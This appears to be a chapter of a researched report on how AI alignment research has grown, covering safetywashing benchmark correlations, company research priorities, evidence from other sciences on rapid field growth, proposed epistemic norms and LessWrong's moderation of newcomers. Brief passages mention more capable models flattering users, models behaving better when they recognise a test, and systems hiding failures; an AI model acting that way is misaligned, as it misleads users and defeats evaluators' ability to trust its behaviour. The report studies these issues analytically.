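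In this account, experienced researchers began to approach the professor with fears about human survival only in 2021, and more strongly in 2022. By then many others were already working on alignment in a narrower, more practical sense. These are one person's memories, but they agree with the growth in safety papers, and the arrival of useful language models can explain most of that growth. They also help explain what the papers are about, since people who came to make chatbots helpful had no particular reason to move on to Carol's problem.

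In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how much safety research overlaps with the ordinary improvement of models. They focused on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. By "safetywashing" they mean presenting better capabilities as progress on safety.

They took 26 chat models and collected their scores on 12 capability benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, general knowledge and common sense. After putting the scores on a common scale, they found the weighted combination on which the models differed most, known as the first principal component. It accounted for about 71% of the variation, which means that models good at one test were usually good at the others. If *B* is the table of standardised scores and *PC₁* is the list of weights, then:

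capability score of model *i* = (*B* · *PC₁*)ᵢ

Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and compared the rankings using Spearman correlation. The correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. They set up every safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
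|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in oversight research) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of answers in conversation | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science (used in oversight research) | 0.78 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' votes between two models | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Discrimination in decisions | 0.33 |
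| CrowS-Pairs | Social stereotypes | 0.29 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Bias when the facts are unclear | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average, so a safety benchmark whose correlation with capabilities is near or above that figure behaves much like another capability test. A company can raise its TruthfulQA score by training a bigger model, without a new safety method. The amount of computing used in training predicted the TruthfulQA ranking just as well, with a correlation of 0.83.

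How researchers measure a property can matter as much as the property itself. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its chance of being right. One measure of calibration error had a correlation of 0.20 with accuracy, while the Brier score, another common measure, had a correlation of 0.96 because it also rewards a model for getting more answers right. A newcomer could therefore improve the Brier score considerably without improving calibration.

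The individual correlations are rough because they come from only 26 models, some of them from the same family. In a sample this small, a correlation of 0.62 is compatible with a true value anywhere between about 0.3 and 0.8. The negative correlations also deserve more attention than Ren and colleagues give them by calling them low, since −0.67 is strong. More capable models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, so more capability would probably have made the problem worse. Researchers who want to work on problems that companies won't solve just by making models more capable could start with this one.

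Ren and colleagues judge oversight research too harshly when they conclude that methods tested on GPQA and QuALITY tend to be relabeled general capability improvements. Oversight researchers can use difficult questions to test whether a person who doesn't know the answer can get the truth from a model that does. They measure how much the person improves, which the model's own score doesn't show. Ren and colleagues make a similar allowance for the Brier score, which they accept as a way to compare different methods on the same model.

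The tested models are now old, and the correlations may differ for current models and newer benchmarks, but the general warning has still influenced later research. *Whose Safety?* cites the study as a reason to keep general gains in reliability out of its safety class. The paper's first screening kept only 27% of the 1,882 papers that a broader classification by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller had labelled as safety, and moved most of the rest to reliability or general machine learning. Work that counts as safety only under the broader definition is more often something developers would want for ordinary commercial reasons.

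### What companies study and what they leave out

The companies also influence the choices of newcomers they don't employ. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers that five AI companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies increasingly studied how to align and test models before release, while most work on ethics and bias came from universities. Company papers on all aspects of generative AI averaged 78 citations and university papers 22, so a newcomer who starts with the best-known papers will read a lot of company research.

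Wentworth wants more work on systems that don't exist yet, while Strauss and colleagues want more on systems already in use. Most researchers study something in between, laboratory models that they can test repeatedly. Strauss and colleagues searched for work on high-risk areas of everyday use, such as medical advice, misinformation and persuasion, and found it in only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. The search used keywords in titles and abstracts, so it probably missed some.

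Strauss and colleagues attribute the companies' choices to commercial incentives and to the influence of people worried about extinction. Their data can't separate the two, because both would lead a company to study alignment before release. A profit motive would also explain why companies publish little about harm from their own products, since such research could help someone sue them.

University researchers who are new to the field may ignore harms in everyday use simply because they have no data, not because they are timid or commercially minded. AI companies hold the records of how people use their systems and rarely share them, so recruiting more ambitious newcomers wouldn't solve the problem.

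The problems people can work on also change as models improve. Hardly any of the conference papers up to 2025 dealt mainly with model deception or control. The break-in at Hugging Face has since given newcomers something concrete to investigate, although OpenAI holds the fullest records. Some people who arrive after the 2026 surge may therefore choose problems closer to the public's fears without being steered. They would have much less to study if a system successfully hid its failures.

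## What rapid growth does to the quality of research

The number of safety papers at the ten conferences covered by *Whose Safety?* rose almost fortyfold between 2020 and 2025. Nobody seems to have measured whether this growth has sped up progress in alignment. The best evidence on what growth does to research comes from other sciences, in studies of fields that became very large, the rush to work on COVID-19, and scientists who changed subject mid-career.

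### Large fields keep citing the same papers

A field can publish so many papers that it is hard for new ideas to get attention. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, looked for signs of this in 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers published between 1960 and 2014. They treated each of the 241 subjects in their database, Web of Science, as a field, and measured its size by the number of papers published in it each year.

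In larger fields, papers that are already highly cited receive a larger share of new citations. When electrical and electronic engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% received 8.6% of the field's citations. At 100,000 papers a year, they received 16.7%, while the share of the least-cited half fell from 43.7% to just over 20%. The most-cited papers also stay highly cited for longer in larger fields. In the largest fields, they receive as many citations each year as the year before, whereas papers just outside the top 1% receive about 17% fewer each year.

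Chu and Evans also used a score for how far a paper disrupts earlier work. It depends on what later researchers cite:

*D* = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*)

Here *a* is the number of later papers that cite the new paper but none of its references, *b* is the number that cite both, and *c* is the number that cite only the references. If five later papers cite only the new one, two cite both and three cite only its references, *D* is (5 − 2)/10, or 0.3. A positive score suggests that the paper has replaced its sources, and a negative score suggests that it has built on them.

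| | Field with 1,000 papers a year | Field with 100,000 papers a year |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between one year's 50 most-cited papers and the next year's | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Median time for a successful paper to reach the top 0.1% | 9 years | under 1 year |
| Papers with a positive disruption score | 49% | 13% |
| Papers among the 5% most disruptive overall | 8.8% | 0.6% |

Chu and Evans suggest that overloaded readers and reviewers make sense of a new paper by relating it to work they already know. A paper unlike anything they know is then less likely to be published or read, and authors learn to write papers that fit. New ideas may also hinder one another. Chu and Evans compare a field to a sandpile. If grains fall slowly, one can eventually set off an avalanche across the whole pile, but if they fall fast, many small avalanches interfere with one another. An idea likewise needs time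 to spread from reader to reader. This could explain why nearly all papers that reach the top of a very large field get there almost at once.

The data fit this account but don't prove it. Fields usually grow as they age, and an old field may keep citing the same papers because they are good. The figures in the table imply that the correlation between successive top-50 lists rises by about 0.25 for each tenfold increase in annual papers. Chu and Evans's *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* adjusts for the year and for lasting differences between subjects, and reports a rise of 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. Almost two-thirds of the apparent effect therefore disappears after the adjustment.

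Citations are also a poor guide to progress. A 1976 article on a method for measuring protein has been the most cited in molecular biology every year since 1982, yet Chu and Evans admit that nobody would call the field stagnant. The disruption score also tends to be lower for papers with long reference lists, whether or not they contain a new idea, because later authors are more likely to cite something on the list.

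Experienced researchers apparently change how they read when there is too much to read, so newcomers may not be the only cause of a growing field's bad habits. In electrical engineering, the same author was about two percentage points more likely to cite a paper in the top 1% when the field was ten times larger. The size of the field when that author started out made far less difference.

### The rush into COVID-19 research

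Chu and Evans studied growth over decades, but a surge of attention brings people into a field within months. The best-measured case is the COVID-19 pandemic. In *The rapid, massive growth of COVID-19 authors in the scientific literature*, Ioannidis, Salholz-Hillel and colleagues (2021) counted 720,801 people who had written 210,183 publications related to COVID-19 by 1 August 2021. They divided science into 174 subfields, and specialists in every one had published on the disease.

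Three years later the total was 718,660 publications by almost two million authors, according to *Covidization and decovidization of the scientific literature and scientific workforce* (Ioannidis, Collins and colleagues, 2024). Those authors made up nearly one in ten of the people who had published anything since the start of 2020. Among the most-cited 2% of scientists in each subfield, 31% had written about COVID-19.

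These numbers overstate how many people changed subject. The search picked up any publication that mentioned COVID-19 in its title, abstract or keywords, so it would count an education researcher who studied online lessons during a lockdown. About 13% of the publications were letters, notes or editorials. Of the 300 authors whose COVID-19 work had the most citation impact, 41 were editors or journalists.

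Readers lost interest in COVID-19 research faster than authors did. Of the 100 most-cited papers published in 2020, 65 were about COVID-19, compared with 24 of the top 100 from 2021 and seven from 2023. COVID-19's share of all publications fell more slowly, from a peak of 4.7% in September 2021 to 1.9% in July 2024, long after recorded deaths had dropped by more than 95%. A scientist who started working on COVID-19 in the second year therefore had far less chance of writing an influential paper than one who started in the first.

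Much of the early COVID-19 research was hasty. *Methodological quality of COVID-19 clinical research* (Jung et al., 2021) compared 686 COVID-19 articles with older articles from the same journals. The median time from submission to acceptance was 13 days for the COVID-19 articles and 110 days for the older ones, and the COVID-19 articles had lower quality scores for every type of study. *Following the science?* (Quinn et al., 2021) looked at four leading medical journals in the first months of the pandemic. Reviewers rated a third of the 54 COVID-19 papers as having a low risk of bias, compared with about three-quarters of the 111 other papers.

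It is less clear that the rush caused the difference. Early in an epidemic, doctors can describe their patients but haven't had time to finish a large trial. The registered report *Estimating the effect of COVID-19 on trial design characteristics* (2023) criticises Jung and colleagues for not adjusting for such differences. Its own comparison with pre-pandemic trials suggests that COVID-19 trials may have been no worse designed than usual, and better in some respects, though much medical research was already poor.

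John Ioannidis, the epidemiologist who led both counts of authors, is more pessimistic. In his conference talk *The covidization of medical science* (2023), he cited reviews that found a low risk of bias in 26% of 463 randomised trials, 5% of 606 prediction models and none of 243 systematic reviews. Without pre-pandemic figures for comparison, this shows that much of the work was weak, but not that quality had fallen. He also says that a study published in The Lancet, supposedly based on records from 671 hospitals, was entirely fake and that its reviewers hadn't noticed.

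Even so, Ioannidis called large randomised trials the greatest success of pandemic research. One of them, the British RECOVERY trial, enrolled tens of thousands of patients under a single plan and showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved the lives of some severely ill patients. Scientists registered more than 3,000 randomised trials of COVID-19 treatments within a year, many too small to settle anything. An extra doctor who joined RECOVERY probably contributed more than an equally able one who started another small trial.

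### What researchers lose by changing subject

Some people who enter alignment after a surge will be established scientists from elsewhere. Ryan Hill and colleagues estimated what such a move costs in *The pivot penalty in research*, published in Nature in 2025. Using millions of papers and patents, they measured how far each piece of work lay from what its author had done before. For papers, they compared the journals in the new reference list with the journals that the author had cited earlier:

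pivot = 1 − (**x** · **y**) / (|**x**| |**y**|)

The list **x** counts how often each journal appears in the new paper's references, and **y** counts the same for the author's earlier papers. The pivot is 0 if the two patterns match and 1 if they have no journal in common. If an author used to cite journals A and B equally and now cites B and C equally, the pivot is 0.5.

Hill and colleagues called a paper a hit if it was among the 5% most cited in its field and year. Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% were hits, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. This gap appeared in nearly every field and at every career stage, and it has grown over the past five decades.

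Hill and colleagues tested whether the pivot itself causes the penalty, since people may change subject because their old work was going badly. They looked at events outside a researcher's control, such as the retraction of somebody else's paper that the researcher had been building on, and still found the penalty. They also found it in work on COVID-19. Researchers who wrote about the disease had moved unusually far from their earlier work. Their papers did well on average because so many people were reading about the pandemic, but those with larger pivots had less impact.

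An anonymous reviewer assessed an earlier version of the paper for The Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of research. In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), the reviewer praised the data but thought the paper should have explored the benefits of pivoting more. The reviewer also questioned the use of journals instead of fields, and suggested other possible explanations, including the timing of rewards. Citations also can't distinguish a worse paper from a good one that readers overlooked because they had never heard of its author.

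Taken at face value, the figures imply that a scientist who hardly changes direction is about 3.4 times as likely to write a hit as one who makes the largest pivot. On a crude calculation, the pivot is still worthwhile if a hit in the new subject is more than 3.4 times as valuable as one in the old. Someone who thinks alignment may decide whether humanity survives will easily accept those odds, but someone who thinks it is one useful branch of computer science may not.

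### Which findings apply to alignment

There is no agreement on how fast a young field should grow, and *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* (2022) notes that the best ways to grow one "remain unclear". Alignment also differs a lot from engineering and medicine, so each of these findings needs some adjustment to apply to it.

Alignment produces about 1,300 conference papers a year on the narrow count. That puts it close to the left-hand column of the table above, where new ideas still rise and nearly half of papers disrupt more than they develop. By size alone, the field could grow several times over before growth did much harm, but alignment papers share many of their reviewers and readers with the rest of machine learning. The same ten conferences accepted about 20,000 papers in 2025.

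The proposed mechanism also depends on how much people can read. Reading every safety paper at these conferences meant reading about one every 11 days in 2020 and about 25 a week in 2025, not counting preprints, company reports or forum posts. Hardly anyone can read that much carefully, so readers probably already rely on familiar names. If citations concentrate, they may well concentrate on companies' papers, which Strauss and colleagues found were already cited several times as often as university papers. The field could then settle early on ideas that companies found convenient to publish.

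AI tools may make this worse, because they allow the number of papers to grow faster than the number of researchers. FQxI's *Risky Business* describes a January 2026 study in which Evans and colleagues examined 41 million papers. Scientists who used AI published more than three times as many papers as those who didn't, and the tools favoured established fields over new ideas. The scientists who adopt AI may have been more productive to begin with, so the tools may not account for the whole difference.

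The pandemic is a better comparison for the speed of a surge, but medicine was a much more settled science than alignment is. Doctors already agreed on what a good trial looked like, so reviewers could use a checklist to identify weak studies. Alignment researchers have few methods that everyone accepts, and they still disagree about which problems are hard. If the rush of newcomers in 2026 lowered the quality of alignment research, it might take years to show.

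Some newcomers to alignment would face little or no pivot penalty. A student who goes straight into the field has little earlier work to leave behind. A machine-learning researcher who starts to study deception in language models will still cite work from many of the same conferences, so the pivot is small. Physicists of the kind Wentworth wants to recruit would make some of the largest pivots. The penalty is an average, so it doesn't rule out his case for recruiting them, and about one in 45 papers with the largest pivots was still a hit. But it weakens the idea that a surge could quickly turn hundreds of outside experts into productive alignment researchers.

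### The case for growth

The strongest reason to want more people in alignment research is that there are so few now. The field has about 600 technical staff, so many ideas have only one or two people working on them. If those people are mistaken or leave, others may not notice that the idea was good.

More papers can help even when the average paper gets worse. Suppose that half of the 160 safety papers from 2023 were sound, and that growth had cut that share to a quarter by 2025. (These shares are invented.) The number of sound papers would still have risen from 80 to about 320. But a reader who picked a 2025 paper at random would have a three in four chance of picking an unsound one.

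Whether that is a good trade depends on what people use the papers for. In a search for new ideas, the bad papers mostly waste time, and 320 good ones are better than 80. But if a company relies on one bad paper to conclude that a model is safe to release, the 320 good ones may not prevent the mistake. Alignment needs both new ideas and reliable evidence of safety, so growth could speed up the search for ideas while making it more dangerous to trust any single result.

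The obvious remedy is for people to check one another's work, which is a good job for newcomers. Someone who repeats a published experiment already has a question and a method, so needs less of a mentor's time than someone starting an original project. If the result doesn't hold up, the field has learned something. But employers want to see original papers, so a fellow with 12 weeks to impress them would be taking a risk by spending that time on a replication. Replication would probably need its own funding.

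Outsiders can also see problems that insiders have grown used to. *Safetywashing*, for example, showed that several popular safety benchmarks mostly tracked general capability. *Studying People to Study AI* surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. Several interviewees, including some technical researchers, similarly doubted that common tests of harm measured what they were supposed to. One said that people have "this obsession with a single metric".

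Psychologists and social scientists have spent decades studying how to measure trust, persuasion and dependence. But the technical researchers in the survey tended to value studies of people less than others did, and to collaborate across disciplines less often. The size of this divide is uncertain because the sample came mainly from one conference, and people who agreed to an interview were probably more interested in studies of people than most.

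Researchers in explainable AI, which tries to make systems give reasons for their outputs, built many methods on the untested assumption that explanations help people work with an AI system. Others later tested this on users and found that explanations could make people rely on the system too much and make worse decisions. Involving a few psychologists from the start might have saved the field a good deal of effort.

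### How good safety papers are, and a proposal for stricter norms

There is almost no direct evidence on the quality of alignment papers. The closest is a small pilot by Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University, in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026). Navaie argues that the field has borrowed its standards from ordinary machine learning, where they serve a different purpose. Machine-learning papers usually show that a system can do something and report its average performance, whereas safety papers often have to show that a system won't do something, even in the worst case and even when somebody is trying to make it.

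To be 95% confident that a model misbehaves in fewer than one case in a thousand, a tester needs about 3,000 independent trials without a single failure. This holds only if the trials resemble real use and the model doesn't behave better when it recognises a test. Most machine-learning researchers would be pleased with a benchmark score of 99.9%, but a safety claim depends on the remaining 0.1%.

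Navaie checked ten alignment papers for five practices. Four of the papers were about training models on human feedback, three about red-teaming and safety evaluation, two about interpretability and one about robustness.

| Practice | Papers, out of 10 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reports worst-case or adversarial results | 4 | 17–69% |
| Meets the standard for transparency and disclosure | 1 | 2–40% |
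| Cites independent verification of its central claim | 0 | 0–28% |
| Discusses remaining risk or uncertainty | 9 | 60–98% |
| Meets the standard for complete reporting | 1 | 2–40% |

Navaie treats the score of zero as the most important result and concludes that independent verification can't be common in alignment research. The pilot is weak evidence for this conclusion, though it may well be true. Navaie did all the coding himself while arguing for the reform that the results support. Replications also usually come after publication, so a new paper can rarely cite a replication of its own central claim, and ten chemistry papers might have scored zero as well. The pilot also has no earlier sample for comparison, so it can't show whether growth has made alignment papers worse. Navaie is preparing a larger study of at least 30 papers with a second coder.

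His proposed remedy is ECAISA, an Epistemic Code for AI Safety and Alignment. It has eight principles, including independent verification and a structured account of what remains uncertain, and a three-level scale that conferences, funders or laboratories can use to score a paper. It requires stronger evidence when a failure would be more severe and irreversible. Because some details could help an attacker or expose a company's secrets, the code also sets out four levels of disclosure. It is meant to let other people inspect and challenge a safety claim, and it doesn't certify that any AI system is safe.

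In a trial on eight alignment papers, agreement in the scoring was 0.79, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. So the scoring can be applied fairly consistently, at least on a small sample. Nobody has yet tested whether papers that score well are more likely to be right.

The bigger obstacle is getting anyone to adopt it. A researcher who follows stricter rules will publish more slowly than rivals who don't, which would hurt newcomers most. Navaie therefore treats adoption as a coordination problem that institutions would have to solve.

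Checking also takes time, which experienced researchers have little of. If one person spent two weeks on each of the 1,282 conference papers from 2025, the work would occupy about 50 people full-time for a year, or one in twelve of the field's technical staff. Checking only the claims that a developer or regulator might rely on would take considerably less time, and newcomers could do part of the work under supervision.

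## How established researchers respond

Newcomers can check other people's papers only if established researchers agree to supervise them. In the summer of 2023, soon after the one-sentence statement on extinction, a supporter of the field described three ways established researchers might react to the new interest. They could shut newcomers out, perhaps out of pride at having been right. They could carry on as before, in which case newcomers would probably turn to better-known figures such as Hinton. Or they could give up some of their research time to guide the newcomers. Some established researchers have instead cut back on research to work on public opinion and policy.

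### Stricter rules on LessWrong

The people who run LessWrong have described their reaction to newcomers in unusual detail. The forum's main subject is rationality, which its members understand as habits of thought that lead to true beliefs and good decisions, and AI was long one topic among several. In 2021 no main topic accounted for more than 30% of posts. In April 2022 posts about AI rose sharply while posts on other topics stayed level, and soon the front page was often almost entirely about AI.

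In *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* (2022), a member of the LessWrong team gives two explanations for the increase in AI posts. Yudkowsky's post about dying with dignity had appeared at about the same time as PaLM and DALL-E 2, and many readers were frightened and wrote down their thoughts. Programmes such as MATS had also begun to produce people who worked on AI safety full-time. The field had been trying to recruit such people, so the increase that worried the team was partly a result of successful recruitment.

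The team feared that people with other things to contribute would see only AI content and leave. It also thought the community's real advantage in alignment was its culture of careful reasoning, which newcomers would need time to learn.

One reader, faced with more posts about AI than anyone could read, was already reading almost none of them and visiting the site less often. This reader also complained that posts seldom cited earlier work, so it was impossible to tell at a glance whether a post made a new point, explained an old one better or unknowingly repeated one. Another reader, who had no technical training, had hidden all posts tagged as AI because they caused severe anxiety, and was close to blocking the whole site. A well-paid software engineer with three children saw no way to help without starting a new career on a lower salary. But one member who had been on the site since it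 began came almost entirely for the discussion of AI.

At first the team changed what people saw without restricting what they could post. The Sequences, Yudkowsky's essays on rationality, run to about 400 posts, so the team compiled a selection that a newcomer could read in a weekend. It also rewrote the site's introductory page and recommended older posts on rationality and general knowledge to balance the new ones on AI. In January 2023 it began ranking front-page posts on rationality and general knowledge as if they had 10 more points from readers' votes, unless a user had already chosen other settings. In *LW Filter Tags (Rationality/World Modeling now promoted in Latest Posts)*, a team member called this a reminder of the site's core values and added that much of the "deluge" about AI was valuable.

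ChatGPT and the warnings of spring 2023 then brought in many more people. LessWrong's traffic was double that of a year earlier, and its team debated whether it would double again or grow fivefold by the end of the year. In April, *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* announced that new users' comments would stay hidden until a moderator approved them, and that nobody could vote until they had earned a few points. A team member compared LessWrong to a university, which has a place for students who aren't yet doing original research but doesn't admit everyone.

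Posts about AI were held to a higher standard than most because there were so many of them. A moderator advised people whose posts fell short to read for about 16 hours, spend four hours on one question they couldn't yet answer, and then write up the result. Some common mistakes were easy to spot, such as proposing an AI that does nothing, which doesn't help when other companies are building AIs that act.

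Another moderator explained that the right standard depends on how many people arrive. Moderators make mistakes, and a stricter standard lets in fewer bad posts but turns away more good ones. As an invented example, suppose that newcomers submit 10 posts a week, four of them good, and that moderators approve 90% of the good posts and 20% of the bad. Readers see about one bad post a week, and the forum rejects a good one every two or three weeks. If submissions rise to 100 a week with the same mix, readers see 12 bad posts a week. A stricter standard that approves only 5% of bad posts and 60% of good ones would cut the bad posts to three a week, but the forum would turn away 16 good ones. A good post would be four times as likely to be rejected as before, even though the newcomers were no worse. The moderators suspected that the newcomers were also less suitable on average, because people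 used to find the forum through related blogs and were now finding it through the news.

Until then, moderators had approved nearly anything earnest or reasonably well written and left readers to vote it down. They began rejecting posts that seemed confused or repeated beginners' questions. They considered refusing all such questions about AI but decided to send them to special threads. They also put rejected posts and comments on a public page, usually with a reason, so that anyone could look for mistakes, as they explained in *[New] Rejected Content Section*.

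Rejecting posts saved readers time. It may also have helped some newcomers, since one beginner said a clear rejection would have been easier to bear than a long series of downvotes. A regular user who looked through the rejected posts found an article in Chinese, a video message to Yudkowsky and a fair number of posts from cranks, and gained respect for the moderators.

The losses are harder to see, because nobody seems to have followed what became of the people the moderators turned away. Some probably had good ideas and gave up. The criteria also favoured newcomers who already thought like members, since moderators could reject a post for ignoring earlier discussion or for lacking habits of thought that the Sequences teach. The team admitted that there was "something sketchy about rejecting criticism", and encouraged critics to show that they understood why members believed what they did.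 That is a reasonable request, but meeting it takes a lot of reading, which makes the critic less of an outsider.

The public page would let researchers from other fields check the moderators' judgement. They could read a mixture of accepted and rejected posts, without knowing which were which, and say which ones they would have published. If they agreed with the moderators about the worst posts but would have published unfamiliar ones that the moderators rejected, the rules would be keeping out unfamiliar work as well as saving time.

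LessWrong's moderators have since had to handle posts written by language models, which they mostly reject when they come from new users. A forum can now receive many more submissions without a surge in the number of people who care about the subject.

### Carrying on with research

In 2023 a technical researcher warned colleagues that public attention could distort their work. Researchers whose friends keep asking about chatbots may drift towards the harms those friends are likely to meet, and others may choose a problem because someone they admire has just called it important. Researchers who were used to being ignored now face other people's expectations, which some find a strain, and following the news takes time away from research. The researcher planned to read fewer news stories, take regular breaks from discussing AI risk, and spend less time on LessWrong and more on the Alignment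 Forum, a related site that carries a selection of more specialised posts.

The same researcher still recommended paying some attention to politics. A technical solution is worth little if no company or government would ever use it, so researchers need some idea of what is politically possible, and they should expect that to change quickly.

This is good advice for one person, but the field would suffer if everyone followed it, because newcomers need mentors and journalists need experts to interview. Many established researchers did make time, and most of MATS's mentors in the winter of 2023–24 were new to the programme.

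Carrying on is easiest to defend when few newcomers will take up the same work. The supporter who described the three responses thought that someone committed to agent foundations might do best to stay there. If new academics took up practical work on current models, theory that might turn out to be very important would become more valuable, because a smaller share of researchers would be doing it. Conference papers have since followed almost exactly that pattern, with hundreds more on interpretability and hardly any more on agent foundations.

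### Guiding newcomers early

The same supporter mainly wanted the community to guide newcomers, and to start at once. A government can pass laws or pay for a new institute, and a professor who takes up alignment can redirect a whole laboratory, so even a small change in what they do may matter more than an established researcher's next paper. A laboratory's research plan is also easier to influence at the start than years later. The community might also soon lose its influence, as more famous people began to speak about the risk.

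The practical suggestions, mostly about manners and explanation, were for researchers to take criticism seriously, show respect for academics and officials, and explain their results in terms newcomers already know. They also included dropping private jargon such as "P(doom)" (a person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe), learning from newcomers' objections, and doing useful jobs that bring little prestige, such as organising events.

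The writer admitted they were not especially close to the alignment field and raised several doubts. Public interest might fade, or people might already be doing this work unnoticed. Closer involvement might help make AI risk a partisan issue. Teaching beginners could also take too much time from more important work, so the writer proposed a modest shift of effort. One reader doubted that "guide" was the right word, because the community would often be only one voice among several.

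The British institute's history supports the argument for starting early. It first hired people from safety organisations and later funded alignment research, though ministers still decided its priorities.

Members of Congress were still asking alignment researchers for advice in 2026, so the fear that the community's influence had peaked in 2023 now looks exaggerated.

### How insiders shape a field

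Guidance helps only if the people giving it are right about where newcomers should go. Research on other sciences gives some reason for caution. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), by the economists Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin, compares the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar subfields whose leaders had lived.

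After a star scientist died, the star's former collaborators published less in the subfield. People who had never worked with the star published 8 or 9% more, and within five years they had made up for the collaborators' decline. Their papers drew on different earlier work and were especially likely to become highly cited.

Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders mostly stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge a leader in the leader's own subfield. Few of the stars had power over grants or journals when they died, so most were probably not using it to keep rivals out. Outsiders were also slower to enter subfields where the star's collaborators were still influential or formed a close group.

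The effect may be weaker in alignment because the field is much younger, its leaders disagree in public, and many newcomers seek them out. But a newcomer who joins a mentor's project and works through the mentor's reading list is more like the study's collaborators than its successful outsiders. That gives some support to Wentworth's wish to keep newly recruited physicists mostly apart from the existing field.

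Established groups can also work separately for years. Researchers in AI ethics study issues such as bias, fairness and accountability, mostly in systems already in use, and they rarely work with AI safety researchers. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers on the two subjects from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They sorted papers and authors into safety and ethics by the papers' vocabulary, and mapped which authors had written together. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between two safety researchers or two ethics researchers.

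Roytburg and Miller's figures imply about 2.8 collaborations within safety and 2.1 within ethics for every one between the two groups. If the same people had chosen their co-authors without regard to subject, only about half of their collaborations would have stayed within a group. Roytburg and Miller also looked at chains of co-authors, in which each person has written with the next. Chains of up to five steps connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the subject labels were shuffled at random.

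The divide is real, but the 83.1% figure probably overstates it. Just over half of the 4,564 authors in the network had published work with vocabulary from both subjects. The two figures are consistent only if Roytburg and Miller excluded these people from the calculation or assigned each of them to one side.

Roytburg and Miller also stress that contact between safety and ethics researchers depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains between the two groups, but the figure was still 52.9% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels. Most of the concentration therefore comes from the general shape of the network, in which a few prolific authors connect everyone else, rather than from the divide between safety and ethics.

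The study can't show whether either group turned anyone away. It also leaves out authors with only one paper, who made up more than three-quarters of the original 20,690 authors and probably included most of the newcomers. Different methods may be enough to keep many of the two groups' researchers apart. For example, safety researchers often attack a model to see what goes wrong, while ethics researchers may audit a system that people already use. Even so, a newcomer whose first co-authors all work on safety will mostly meet other safety researchers. If a surge sends a thousand newcomers to the existing mentors, the divide is likely to grow with the field.

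### Leaving research for public work

When the public began to listen in 2023, some people close to the field felt that the field had little ready to say. In *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* (2023), a long-time LessWrong reader asked why nobody had spent the previous 10 or 15 years preparing public explanations, training people to speak to the media and building political contacts.

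Dan Hendrycks, who leads the Center for AI Safety, replied that he had begun to prepare in 2022. He had long expected Google to see AI as a threat to its search engine once language models did well enough on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and he thought they would do so in 2023. At a rich person's party before ChatGPT came out, he had also met well-connected people who were becoming much more anxious about AI. He therefore did substantially less technical work that year and spent the time explaining the risks.

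He wrote one paper to help machine-learning researchers analyse how their work affected the risk of extinction, and another for a lay audience about how natural selection might favour AI systems over people. He finished the second paper months before GPT-4 came out but held it back until the release so that more people would notice it. His centre also ran a competition for short arguments about AI risk. It showed that he couldn't leave the writing to the community, though he used some of the entries in a long overview of catastrophic risks. He also started a textbook, because he thought the only way to become an expert on the subject was to live in Berkeley. Another commenter thought this was an exaggeration.

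Hendrycks had started several of these projects before the surge, so he must have expected something, though he described his reasons afterwards, and people easily remember a hunch as foresight. He didn't give up research for good, since he co-authored *Safetywashing* in 2024. The British taskforce turned to safety research within weeks of the centre's one-sentence statement, and no technical paper of 2023 had such a visible effect on a government.

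Other commenters defended the community's record. One argued that the community had been small and that its members with a talent for public work were already doing it. Rob Miles had made videos about AI safety since 2017, Kelsey Piper had written for Vox since 2018, and Jason Matheny had founded a policy research centre. Most of the others, the commenter said, were computer scientists with no particular gift for talking to people, and any media plan would have gone out of date every couple of years. Another commenter rejected the question and credited 20 years of preparation with the sympathetic press coverage, the eminent signatories and the British money.

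A researcher at an AI company had expected alignment to become a mainstream subject and public discussion of it to get worse, and took the job partly to advise people who make important decisions. The researcher thought this had gone fairly well, though outsiders would see little evidence of it. Still, the change came faster than expected. With more warning, the researcher would have wanted the community to have some very ambitious demands ready.

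A volunteer who had helped build several websites for newcomers was more critical, saying that the community had many thinkers but few people who got things done, and that the thinkers sometimes discouraged attempts to reach a wide audience. The explanations are compatible, because a small community with little faith in the public would have had few people available for outreach and little interest in it.

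The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, treated mass persuasion as a distraction for decades but have turned to the public in recent years, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. In February 2026, Yudkowsky and Soares met Bernie Sanders at MIRI's office, and in March, Soares spoke at a San Francisco protest against the AI race.

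### Speaking out from inside the companies

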